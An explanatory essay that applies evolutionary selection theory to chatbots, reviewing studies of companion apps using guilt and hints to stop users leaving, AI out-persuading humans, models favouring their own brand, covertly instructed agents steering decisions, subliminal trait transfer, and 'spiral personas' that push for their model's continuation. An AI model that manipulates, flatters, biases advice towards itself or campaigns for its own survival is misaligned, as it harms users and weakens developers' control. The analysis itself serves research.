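They then held 200 conversations on each of six popular apps, 1,200 in all. The abstract calls these real farewells, but GPT-4o played the user. After four exchanges, the researchers sent a goodbye from a prepared list and recorded the reply. They sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics, and some replies fitted more than one:

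- complaining that the user was leaving too soon (34%)
- implying that leaving would hurt the chatbot (21%)
- pressing the user to answer a question (20%)
- hinting at something the user would miss (16%)
- describing physical restraint, such as grabbing the user's arm (13%)
- carrying on as if the user had not said goodbye (3%)

PolyBuzz used at least one of these in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. The five apps averaged 37.4%. Flourish, which belongs to a public benefit corporation, never used any. This suggests that the behavior depends on how a company designs its app, though the evidence is limited because Flourish is the only exception.

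To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with a companion running on GPT-4. Each person then said goodbye and received either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies. The researchers left out the tactic of ignoring the goodbye. Participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

People stayed for 16 seconds on average after the chatbot replied with a polite farewell. All five tactics kept them longer, ranging from 42 seconds in total when the chatbot pleaded not to be abandoned to 98 seconds when it hinted that it had one more thing to say. People who got the hint sent 3.6 further messages on average, compared with 0.2 after the polite farewell.

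Curiosity explained the effect of the hint, while anger led people to write more without staying longer. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply. In about three quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and many did so politely. This is also good evidence for the fourth premise, because the tactics kept people in conversations they were trying to end.

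The gain in use may not last, because in another of the experiments the same tactics made people more inclined to quit the app and to criticise it to others. The hint added 82 seconds to a 15-minute conversation, but only if the user said goodbye. At the farewell rates on Flourish and Cleverbot, it would add between 9 and 19 seconds to the average conversation, or about 1 to 2%. By this rough estimate, an app that lost more than 2% of its users over the tactic would end up with less use than before. The study measured whether people intended to quit, not whether they did, so the net effect on use is unknown.

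It is also unclear what would be copied more if the tactic worked. Each additional message runs the model a little longer, which slightly increases serving directly, but the company that owns the app benefits more. On several of these apps, people chat with characters, many written by other users, and a character's instructions may produce the plea to stay. If so, the company could replace the underlying model and keep the plea, as it could with flattery that comes from an app's instructions.

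General chatbots have used milder versions of these tactics. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce what it called teaser-style phrasing, giving "You'll never believe…" as one example. This phrasing resembles the hint that worked best in the experiment. OpenAI has not published how the update affected use, but the update shows that a developer can select against such a habit after noticing it. In October 2025, the company had also added guidance that its models should avoid language that could encourage emotional reliance on them.

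### Rules on companion chatbots

Governments have started to limit this way of increasing use. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that it is not human. Legislators dropped an earlier provision against rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, a technique that encourages compulsive use. The law also does not forbid a chatbot to plead with an adult who wants to leave.

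China's rules on human-like AI interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 barred companion services from obstructing users who wanted to leave. It also required them to stop promptly when asked and to show a reminder after two hours of continuous use. The South China Morning Post reported in July that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable human-like custom agents as the rules approached. If they did, a regulator reduced the number of copies of a whole class of chatbot, whether or not each one manipulated anyone.

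Such rules limit the copying advantage by making the trait costly to the company whose AI has it. They work best against behaviour an inspector can recognise, such as ignoring a user's goodbye. Warmth and memory for personal details are much harder to prohibit, since people have good reasons to want both.

### How persuasive chatbots are

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about something unrelated to politics.

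The AI's human opponents included the best performers from a four-round persuasion tournament and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, received pay for their research and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. The AI's lead was 8.2 points over ordinary members of the public and, in a later experiment, 5.9 points over professional canvassers.

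The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters with eight hours of coaching. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the limited one made about 12. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants were poor at telling which persuaders had made things up.

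In the last experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence.

These effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the canvassers nor the AI had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

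This is strong evidence that AI changes what people think and, briefly, what they do, but it doesn't support the second premise. The donation goes to Save the Children and doesn't increase the number of copies of Claude, so in the linear model, a is large and b is zero. Claude would gain copies only if it persuaded people about something that affects copying, such as whether to renew a subscription, which company to buy from, or whether a government should restrict AI.

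The fading of persuasive effects matters less for a subscription than for an election. A subscriber decides each month whether to renew, and a chatbot may talk to that person every day, so even a short-lived effect could influence that decision. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the consequences may depend on how often people talk with AI. Nobody has published an experiment in which a chatbot tries to talk people out of cancelling their subscription to it.

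Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, came somewhat closer. They gave 233 participants hypothetical decisions to make with the help of an AI agent. Some agents had secret instructions to steer people towards harmful options, which in the financial scenarios included products designed to create dependence. With these agents, about 60% of financial decisions shifted towards a harmful option, compared with 28% with a neutral agent (36% in the paper's abstract). In emotional scenarios, the figures were 42% and 13%. Most participants still found the manipulative agents helpful. However, the researchers wrote the agents' instructions, and none of the products was the agent itself.

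A persuasive model could also gain copies through its customers. A political campaign or fundraising firm that reads Hackenburg and colleagues' results might rent the model that performed best. The provider would then run more copies of that model because it is persuasive, but the customer would have bought it knowingly and for its own benefit. The voters and donors might be worse off, but they do not decide whether to copy the model.

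### Models that favour their own kind

People already ask chatbots which software to buy and whether to adopt AI at all, so a slight bias in the answers could affect how widely models are copied, even if a chatbot never argues for its own survival.

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tested whether models favor options that match their own identity, using job candidates, security software and medical chatbots. For example, a GPT model judged a medical chatbot powered by GPT. The models rated the matching option significantly higher in 20 of 24 tests. GPT-4o did so in all 12 of its tests, and Google's Gemini was less consistent.

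The preference followed the name that the researchers gave the model. In one set of 12 comparisons, changing the assigned identity changed the ratings significantly in 11. This matters for the feedback test because the bias would help whichever model has the favoured name. A company's app normally gives its model the correct name, so the company would benefit, but the next model it sells under the same brand might gain more copies than the one that gave the advice.

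The effect could also favour models that are already popular. Suppose that 60% of hospitals ask a GPT model which medical chatbot to buy and 10% ask a Gemini model. If each model's bias wins its own brand one extra contract in every twenty consultations, the GPT brand gains contracts at 3% of hospitals and the Gemini brand at 0.5%, a sixfold difference due only to how many hospitals consult each model.

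Other biases help AI in general. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 mostly preferred model-written product descriptions and summaries of scientific papers to those written by people, and did so more often than human judges. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed the results and detected no preference for a model's own writing beyond the general preference for model-written text. If model-written text benefits whichever model wrote it, the bias gives AI systems an advantage over human writers but not over one another.

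*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models repeatedly put AI first when people ask for advice in areas including investments, study and careers. *BiasLab* (2026) found that models uniformly preferred AI-assisted hiring, and warns organisations not to rely on a model's own assessment when deciding whether to use AI in hiring. However, *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) compared what eight models stated about algorithms and human experts with the choices they made, and found no uniform bias towards either.

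These studies measured what models recommend, but almost none measured whether people follow the advice. *BiasLab* cites an experiment in which people who received recommendations from a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favored up to 90% of the time. If software buyers are similarly compliant, self-preference could affect many copying decisions. An experiment could test this by giving companies advice from either a biased model or a neutral one and recording which product they buy.

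The table compares the traits by how far the evidence reaches from people's reactions to copying.

| Trait | Effect measured | Copy event affected | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | People rate an approving chatbot more highly and intend to return; users in OpenAI's live test preferred the flattering version | OpenAI made that version the default, then withdrew it within days | Good for people's intentions; moderate for copying, since the update changed other things too |
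| Attachment | Users protested against GPT-4o's withdrawal | OpenAI restored GPT-4o to paid users for six months, but refused to keep it in February 2026 | Moderate; the protest affected a real decision, but attachment was only one of its motives |
| Engagement | Manipulative goodbyes kept people for 42 to 98 seconds, against 16 | A little more serving of the model | Strong for staying longer; weak for copying, since people were also more inclined to quit |
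| Persuasion | AI changed opinions and raised donations more than human experts did | None | Strong for persuasion; none for copying |
| Self-preference | Models favoured options that matched their own identity in 20 of 24 tests | Possibly the choice of which model to buy | Good for the bias; none for what buyers do |

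## What is copied, and whether the traits are inherited

Even if warmth or flattery gets a model copied more, the trait becomes more common over successive models only if the copies have it too, which is the third premise. Whether they do depends on what passes from one AI system to the next. This could be the weights, the developer's training recipe and data, the system prompt, or a pattern of text that people and models repeat to each other.

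Plant and animal breeders use a simple formula to work out how much of a selected trait reaches the next generation, and a version of it works for models. Score a group of chatbots for flattery. Let S be the average score of those that leave descendants, counting each model once per descendant, minus the average score of the whole group. Suppose that for every point by which a model exceeds the group's average, its descendants exceed it by h points. Suppose also that something shifts all descendants by d points, whichever model they come from. The average score then changes by

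R = hS + d

In the Price formula, S is the first term and (h − 1)S + d is the second. Suppose S is 2. If every copy is exact, h is 1 and d is 0, so the average rises by 2 points. If descendants keep only a quarter of the difference, h is 0.25 and the average rises by 0.5 points. If developers also train every descendant to flatter half a point less, d is −0.5 and the average doesn't change.

### Weights and families of models

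A copied weights file is normally identical to the original, so h is 1 for any trait that depends only on the weights. New variation comes from people who alter the file, mostly by fine-tuning it, but also by merging two models or quantizing one (storing its numbers less precisely so that it runs on smaller computers).

In *Darwin's LLMs*, the blogger bturtel argues that models already meet Lewontin's conditions, since altered models keep most of their parents' traits unless fine-tuning overwrites them. On this view, the replicator is a trait or pattern of weights that leads people to copy the model, and the model is only its vehicle, as a body is for a gene. This is plausible, but bturtel gives no measurements of how much of the parents' traits survives fine-tuning.

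The largest body of data on families of models comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models. For *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected records of 1.86 million models and built family trees from the developers' notes on which model they started from. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, heads a family of 147 models over five generations. Only two of its 18 direct descendants, both fine-tuned versions, had descendants of their own.

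Laufer and colleagues treated each model's record, which lists details such as its licence, languages and task, as a rough equivalent of DNA. They compared fine-tuned models by how many terms their records shared, giving more weight to rare terms. Related models were much more alike than models picked at random, but models fine-tuned from the same parent were more like each other than like the parent.

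Random copying errors alone would not explain why siblings are closer to each other than to their parent. Suppose each child differs from its parent by a shift d that all the children share, plus an independent random change with variance v. The average squared difference is then d² + v between parent and child, and 2v between siblings. Siblings are closer to each other than to their parent only if d² is greater than v, so the shared shift must account for more than half of the average squared change from parent to child.

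Individual traits tended to change in consistent directions. Child models had a different licence from their parent in 15% of 320,065 cases, and 84% of the changes among the most common licences followed a single ordering, broadly from restrictive to permissive. The listed task changed in 23% of cases, and 95% of those changes followed one ordering. Later models also listed fewer languages, with a strong trend towards English, and had shorter documentation.

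Laufer and colleagues call these trends drifts, though biologists use that word for success by chance. They suggest that the trends reflect pressures such as the market for English-language products. But they measured the change between parents and children, which belongs in d, and did not measure whether English-only models leave more descendants, which would be S. The shift toward English might happen simply because developers prefer to fine-tune multilingual models for English.

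The licences also show that restrictions can be less heritable than abilities. Google's licence for its Gemma models restricts uses including sexual chatbots, but developers who alter a Gemma model and change its licence most often choose one without such restrictions. The original developer's rule may therefore disappear from the records of a model's descendants, even though the descendants could still do what the rule was meant to prevent.

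None of this shows whether flattery passes from parent to child, because the records don't describe the models' behaviour. About 30% of derivative models have documentation with a phrase such as "automatically generated", so some of the resemblance between siblings may arise because the same software wrote their descriptions. Researchers could measure h for flattery directly by giving the same sycophancy test to a few hundred parents and their fine-tuned children and finding how well the parents' scores predict the children's.

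### Traits in apparently unrelated data

A developer can also train a new model on an older one's answers, as in distillation. If the answers are full of praise, the new model will probably learn to praise people. The developer can fairly easily stop this kind of inheritance by reading the answers and deleting the flattering ones.

A 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues suggests that deletion might not always be enough. They told a model, the teacher, that it loved a particular animal, such as cats, and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned another model, the student, on the numbers alone. Afterwards, the student sometimes named cats as its favourite animal. They called this subliminal learning. They found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and for four animals in a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family.

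This would be an unusual form of heredity, because a trait could spread without anyone copying the weights or seeing the trait in the data. bturtel suggests that traits could spread this way much faster than by reproduction, since models train on internet text, some of which other models wrote.

Subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's traits from seemingly unrelated training data, seems fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with small models whose weights are public. LoRA is a common fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. In Qwen, a preference for cats passed on best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins did not pass on at any rank. When they trained all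 the weights instead of an add-on, the effect disappeared.

Whether the student picked up the trait also depended on the system prompt. Before training, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about animals. After training at rank 32 on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, it did so in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training, which begins by telling the model that it is Qwen. Without that prompt, the figure was 12.9%. Switching off the add-on only where the model processed the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect for the animals tested this way.

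"Artifact" may be slightly too strong a word, since many developers use LoRA, as did El and Zou in the experiment described below. Cloud and colleagues' results with OpenAI's models are also harder to explain, because the company does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. But a trait that disappears when someone edits the system prompt is a poor candidate for long-term inheritance. If distillation does pass on flattery, it more likely does so through the flattering answers themselves.

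### The recipe and the data

When a company trains a new base model, it can reuse the old model's training recipe, including the data, the reward signals and how much each signal counts, but it doesn't copy the weights. Variation comes from engineers who change the recipe, as OpenAI's did when they added thumbs-up ratings to GPT-4o's rewards.

Marginal Revolution's *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure* (2026), a post on an economics blog, applies the idea of reproduction to this kind of succession. A customer who likes one of OpenAI's models gives the company revenue, may influence other people's choices, and will probably buy the next generation. In that sense, the model "reproduces" because it pleased the customer, which creates incentives to be useful and to be sycophantic.

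A company with a popular model can afford to train another, but the next model won't necessarily have the same manner. For flattery to be inherited, the company must also conclude that customers liked it and train the next model to flatter them too. Inheritance therefore depends on the company's beliefs about its customers, which can be wrong.

A training recipe can also produce the same trait in unrelated models. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. For each item, 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between two versions. They then fine-tuned the model on the version most of the simulated people preferred. In a second method, they also trained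 it to predict the audience's comments.

GPT-4o checked the results for five kinds of harmful content in each of two models, and harmful content increased in nine of the ten comparisons. The share of Qwen's social media posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.0% with the first method and 4.8% with the second. In sales pitches, Llama's rate of misrepresentation rose from 2.3% to 2.4% or 2.6%, depending on the method. In one pitch for a watch case, a trained model described the material as silicone, which the product description did not mention.

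The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell from 7.8% to 6.6% or 5.5%, so the same training can have opposite effects on different starting models. Most of the increases were also small in absolute terms. With the first method, Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by more than half, but from 0.9% of pitches to 1.4%. The audience chose those pitches over the untrained model's less than a tenth of a percentage point more often than chance, so the extra falsehoods seem to have barely helped and look more like a by-product of the training than a sales technique.

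The gain in appeal carried over to real people in the one case El and Zou tested. Participants chose the trained Llama's product description in 520 of 925 paired comparisons (56%).

The audience's choices determined which pitches El and Zou trained on, not which models were kept, so the experiment shows the effect of training rather than selection among copies. The misleading pitches also sold products such as watch cases, which does not increase the number of copies of Qwen or Llama. The experiment bears on the third premise because one recipe moved two unrelated models in the same direction on most measures. If a company rewards approval in every generation, its models will be similarly flattering even if none inherits the trait from another. In the formula, d is then positive and h is zero, and the effect lasts only as long as the company keeps the recipe.

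### System prompts that evolve

A system prompt is text, so a developer can copy it exactly, edit it in minutes and use it with a new model. Its effect may be copied less exactly, because a different model can respond differently to the same words.

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested whether prompts can evolve. Each population had 20 AI agents, which all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent was given the same arithmetic problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936). Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

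The researchers compared two payment rules. Under one, a wrong answer cost 500 units. Under the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but an agent paid one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) it wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, they removed it and picked a parent at random from the five most profitable survivors. Sonnet 4.6 rewrote the parent's prompt "with variation" to make a new agent. The agents never learned the payment rule or how well they had done, and they had no memory of earlier rounds.

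A neutral control had no money. Each round, the researchers removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. They ran each version ten times, and the table gives the averages.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per agent, first to last round | Original prompts with descendants at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 |
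| Charge for each token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 |
| Neutral control | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 |

The payment rules explain the direction of the first two results. With the fine, an agent gains 100 units when it is right and loses 400 when it is wrong, so it has to be right at least 80% of the time to avoid losing money. With the charge, it breaks even at 100 tokens, whatever it answers. An agent that wrote 309 tokens would lose 209 units a round and go bankrupt in the fifth round. Prompts that discouraged working things out therefore spread quickly. One late prompt began "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the ten runs, every agent at the end descended from a single original prompt.

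Accuracy fell as a by-product of selection for short answers, because agents that write less also calculate less well. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between tokens written and accuracy was 0.82.

The rise to 94% has to be compared with the control, where accuracy also rose, by 29 points. With ten runs, the rise in the control could be chance, or Sonnet 4.6 may tend to add instructions that encourage more careful work whenever it rewrites a prompt. That tendency would be a positive d, a change in transmission that needs no selection. The difference from the control at the end is therefore the safer measure of selection. Accuracy ended 27 points above the control with the fine and 57 points below it with the charge, and both differences were statistically significant. The extra tokens that agents used under the fine were not clearly different from the control.

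Pilgrim and colleagues have shown that prompts can meet all of Lewontin's conditions and that selection can then change behaviour without any agent intending it. They describe the design as deliberately minimal. It used one model and one kind of problem, with no users and no flattery, and the team set the rules of payment and replacement themselves. To test the claim about flattery, researchers would have to replace the payment rule with people who decide which agent to keep using, and measure how much the surviving prompts encourage praise.

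The collapse in accuracy suggests how flattery might spread without anyone choosing it. If prompts that make a chatbot encouraging also tend to make it flattering, a company that keeps whichever prompt brings people back could end up with more of both traits.

### Patterns of text that move between models

The remaining candidate is a persona that isn't tied to any one model. In 2025, some chatbot users described similar AI characters, often preoccupied with spirals and their own continuity, and posted text online that could bring out the same character in another conversation. Adele Lopez documented these "spiral personas" in an essay that compared them to parasites.

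*Persona Parasitology*, a 2026 forum post, argues that the parasite, meaning the thing that replicates, is a pattern of information that can exist in both models and people. Although the chatbot persona reappears in each new conversation, the post considers it more like a symptom. The persona is not what reproduces, just as a person who spreads the pattern is not. A footnote compares the pattern to a prion, a misfolded protein that makes other proteins misfold in the same way.

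A persona's apparent intentions are therefore a poor guide to the pattern's effects. A persona could be sincerely friendly and still belong to a pattern whose spread harms people. The post suggests that selection might favour personas that appear to suffer, or do suffer, when a company retires their model, because distress moves people to act.

This pattern would be inherited much less faithfully than weights. According to the post, features that help it spread, such as requests for continuity and advocacy for AI rights, are likely to survive as it moves between models, while decorations such as spirals and alchemical symbols change. The post also lists reasons the comparison with biology could fail. People and models can mix pieces of text freely, so strains may not stay distinct, and within months companies replace the models that the pattern depends on.

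One commenter on the post says that new cases seem to have largely stopped once GPT-4o was gone, which would be surprising if the pattern could move easily into other models. The commenter concludes that the behaviour came from GPT-4o's training and that the talk of seeds and spores was mostly decoration. This is an impression, not a count, but researchers could test it by giving the same seed text to GPT-4o's remaining versions and to newer models and comparing how often each produces the persona.

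Even if the pattern does replicate, it can spread without helping the model. A persona that urges people to campaign for GPT-4o could help both the persona and the model persist. But if the same text then moves to a rival's chatbot, the pattern gains a copy with no benefit to GPT-4o.

### Does gradient descent leave anything to select?

Another commenter on *Persona Parasitology* objects that models do not evolve by natural selection. Developers produce them by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights to reduce errors or increase reward. The commenter regards everything a chatbot does in conversation as a by-product of this process, or what biologists call a "spandrel". The commenter also argues that there is no reproductive loop unless one counts copying the weights as birth and deleting them as death, and that selection has no variation to act on because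 the copies contain no errors.

Two parts of this objection are weaker than they look. It is as reasonable to count copying as reproduction for a model as for a virus, since both depend on outside machinery to be copied. And Lewontin's conditions require variation but do not specify its source, so gradient descent can supply it, as it did for the many versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI chose between in April 2025.

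The objection is much stronger as a claim about where complicated behaviour comes from. In living things, selection builds complicated adaptations by preserving small improvements over many generations. A company chooses between released versions only a few times a year, while gradient descent adjusts the weights a great many times during the training of each version. If a chatbot is good at keeping people's approval, training is therefore a more likely source of that skill than repeated selection among models. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to recognise susceptible users within a few rounds of training, with no population of competing models.

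Selection among versions could still affect how common such a skill is, even if it did not create the skill. The third premise requires only this effect, as long as later versions inherit the chosen version's traits.

### When the developer trains the trait out

That condition fails most clearly when a developer decides to remove the trait. The newsletter The Diff attributes GPT-4o's sycophancy to selection, arguing that the models that last are those that behave as if they want people to be happy. But it also describes the sycophancy as "since tuned-down". According to OpenAI, GPT-5 encouraged less emotional reliance than GPT-4o, so it did not simply inherit the selected trait.

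Some of GPT-4o's personality may have returned through the training recipe, since OpenAI used feedback from GPT-4o's users to shape the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI could try to keep the warmth that users asked for without the flattery, but whether it succeeded depends on how separable the two are. Cheng and colleagues could vary a reply's tone and its endorsement of the user independently, which suggests that warmth and flattery are at least partly separable.

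The developer's control is also limited by what it measures. In the earlier example, S was 2 and descendants kept a quarter of the difference, so selection would add 0.5 points of flattery per generation. A developer that removes all 0.5 points keeps the average steady. If its tests detect only the obvious flattery and it removes 0.4 points, the average rises by 0.1 points per generation, or one point after ten generations, as long as selection stays equally strong.

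Models with public weights are harder to correct. A developer can publish a less flattering version but cannot change the copies that people have already downloaded, and anyone can fine-tune the new version to flatter again. Thousands of separate developers decide what to remove, so a flattering version can persist even if only a few of them want to keep it.

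## When dependence on people favours helping them

In 1863, the novelist Samuel Butler suggested that machines would probably treat people kindly, because they would depend on people much as people depend on animals. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) starts from his remark and examines when it holds. If Butler was right, the fourth premise should usually fail. A model that harmed people would lose copies, since even a model with public weights needs somebody to download and run it.

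A model's dependence on people favours helping them only if the events that copy the model are the same ones that do people good. Tapeworms depend entirely on their hosts but do not help them.

### Parasites that share their host's route

Dawkins argued that the most revealing thing about a parasite is how its genes reach the next generation. Some bacteria live inside wood-boring beetles and travel to new hosts in the beetles' eggs. Anything that helps the beetle lay more eggs also spreads the bacteria, so selection on both favours the same traits. Dawkins thought that such parasites would eventually become hard to distinguish from their host's own genes, which also cooperate because they leave the body in the same eggs or sperm.

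A fluke that lives in a snail spreads through its own larvae, which swim off to find another animal. Some infected snails have unusually thick shells. Dawkins suggested that the extra protection benefits the fluke, while the snail would do better to use the material for reproduction.

Mitochondria share only some of their host's routes to the next generation, since they usually pass to offspring through eggs but not through sperm or pollen. In some plants, mitochondrial genes stop the plant from making pollen, which does not reduce the mitochondria's own transmission.

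People do not pass chatbots to their children, so the comparison has to be with events that benefit both the person and the chatbot. Suppose a hospital renews its contract for a chatbot only if doctors later find that its advice was sound. Good advice then helps the patients and keeps the chatbot in service. If a subscriber renews because he enjoys the conversations, the chatbot stays in service whether or not its advice was good. His enjoyment has some value, so what keeps the chatbot in service still partly overlaps with what benefits him.

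A user may even return because the chatbot has made him worse at managing without it. Hu-Bolz and Stovold (2025), in *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?*, describe a loop in which people ask a chatbot because it takes less effort than finding something out themselves, get worse at finding things out, and so ask more often. They call this characteristic of a parasitic relationship, because the chatbot gains information while the user loses an ability. They simulated one user, one chatbot and one environment, with no human participants, so they assumed the loss of ability rather than observing it.

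### The trade-off between harm and transmission

A parasite with its own route still needs its host to last long enough to pass it on. In 1982, the epidemiologist Roy Anderson and the ecologist Robert May analysed this using R₀, the number of new infections that one infected host causes when nobody else has caught the disease yet:

R₀ = βN / (μ + α + ν)

Here β is the transmission rate and N is the number of hosts. The denominator adds up the rates at which infections end, because the host dies of something else (μ), dies of the infection (α) or recovers (ν). If a parasite could do less harm without any drawback, selection would make it harmless. Usually it can't, because a parasite that multiplies faster inside its host spreads more easily and also does more damage. Selection favours extra harm as long as β rises by a larger percentage than the denominator.

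Myxoma virus killed almost every rabbit it infected when Australian scientists released it in 1950. Within a few years, less deadly strains had become the most common, because their hosts lived longer, which gave mosquitoes more time to pick up the virus. These strains still killed most of the rabbits they infected.

The same arithmetic applies to a chatbot persona that spreads when its users recruit others. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of users leave each month for ordinary reasons. With a mild persona, each user recruits 0.2 people a month and harm drives away another 5% of users, so each user recruits 0.2 / (0.10 + 0.05) = 1.33 people before leaving. With a harsher persona, each user recruits 0.5 people a month but harm drives away another 40%, so the total is only 0.5 / (0.10 + 0.40) = 1, and the mild persona spreads better. But if each user of the harsher persona also leaves behind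 a post that later recruits one more person, its total rises to 2, and it spreads better than the mild one.

*Persona Parasitology* applies this reasoning to the pattern of text behind the spiral personas and predicts how much harm each way of spreading will allow.

| How the pattern spreads | Closest biological parallel | Expected harm to people |
|---|---|---|
| A user keeps up a long private relationship with a chatbot | Direct contact | Low, since the user has to stay able and willing to continue |
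| A user posts about it on Reddit or Discord | An intermediary, as mosquitoes are for malaria | Higher, since the user only has to function long enough to post |
| Posts end up in the training data of later models | Contaminated surroundings | Highest, since the user's condition no longer matters after the upload |
| AI systems pass it to one another | Direct contact between AI systems | Unclear, but nothing selects against harming people |

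The post qualifies some of these predictions. An obviously unwell person is a poor advocate, but a public breakdown also attracts attention. Even the first route could be harmful if it favours personas that make people as devoted as they can be while still functioning.

Ordinary subscription chatbots mostly depend on the first route, so the theory predicts that severe harm will be rare among their regular users, since somebody in hospital is unlikely to keep paying. This dependence doesn't protect users from harm that leaves them able to pay, such as the poorer judgement that Cheng and colleagues found in people whose chatbot had endorsed them.

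### How the prediction has fared

*Persona Parasitology* predicted that distinct strains of AI persona would appear within about a year, some suited to long relationships and others to rapid spread, and aimed at different platforms and audiences. If the personas still looked uniform in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection. Personas that spread by several routes at once would also count against the comparison with parasites.

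So far the phenomenon looks uniform. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența Artificială și-a creat propria religie, Spiralismul*, a Romanian news report, describes the same language, concerns and aims whichever model people used. TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* also reports similar themes across unrelated accounts and different companies' models. Adele Lopez, who first documented the personas, estimated about 10,000 cases at one point in 2025, though the number is uncertain.

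The spirals have lasted too, contrary to the expectation in the post that such decorations would change. The post did include the possibility that spirals might turn out to be useful in some way.

There may also have been too little spreading for selection to have much effect. According to SMARTmania's *AI chatboti si vymysleli vlastní víru. Misionáře si našli mezi lidmi*, a Czech report, many of the accounts got almost no response and were effectively writing for one reader. In Anderson and May's terms, β was tiny for most of them. Many went quiet after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, although Lopez says about half are still running. The post had warned that strains might take longer to separate if the affected population stayed sparse.

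SMARTmania also reports that people can lead almost any model into a similar state, including Google's small Gemma 3 4B. Gemma's training data ends in August 2024, before the first case Lopez knows of, so it cannot have learned the persona from posts about it. More likely, models that learned from similar text respond to long, intimate conversations in similar ways. Jacobs (2026) reports in *Spiralism* that researchers are warning about odd feedback loops in chatbots. A loop that starts afresh in each conversation would explain the resemblance without selection.

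These reports mostly look back at 2025, and none compares how much harm each route did. So the prediction about distinct strains is doing badly, and the one about harm is still untested. Lopez's essay, *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, describes most cases as parasitic, some as benign, and psychosis as the exception. That range might fit the post's expectation of many mild cases and a few severe ones, but people rarely report mild cases, so nobody knows the proportions.

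### An honest chatbot and a flattering one

For most chatbots the main copy event is much simpler than recruitment: a user comes back, and the company keeps running the model. A small invented example shows when this rewards usefulness. Suppose that a chatbot's return rate, the share of its users who come back each month, is

Return rate = 0.5 + 0.1 × usefulness + 0.05 × flattery

An honest chatbot scores 1 for usefulness and 0 for flattery, so it keeps 60% of its users each month. A flatterer scores 0.8 for usefulness and 1 for flattery, so it keeps 63%. If they start with equal numbers of users, and new users divide between them in the same proportions as returning ones, the ratio of the flatterer's users to the honest chatbot's grows by 5% a month. After 14 months the flatterer has about 66% of the users.

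In this example, a point of usefulness raises the return rate twice as much as a point of flattery. The flatterer still wins because it gives up only 0.2 points of usefulness, which lowers its return rate by 0.02, and gains a full point of flattery, which raises it by 0.05. It would win with any weight on flattery above 0.02. If that weight stays at 0.05, the honest chatbot wins only if the weight on usefulness is above 0.25.

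The first term of the Price formula, the covariance between a trait and copying, measures how fast this lowers quality. The average return rate is 61.5%, so the honest chatbot's relative copying rate is 0.60 / 0.615 = 0.976 and the flatterer's is 1.024. Average usefulness starts at 0.900, and the covariance is

Cov(Z, W) = (1 × 0.976 + 0.8 × 1.024) / 2 − 0.900 ≈ −0.002

If neither model changes, the second term is zero and average usefulness falls to about 0.898 after one month. This drop is far too small for any user to notice, but the average keeps falling towards 0.8 as the flatterer replaces the other model.

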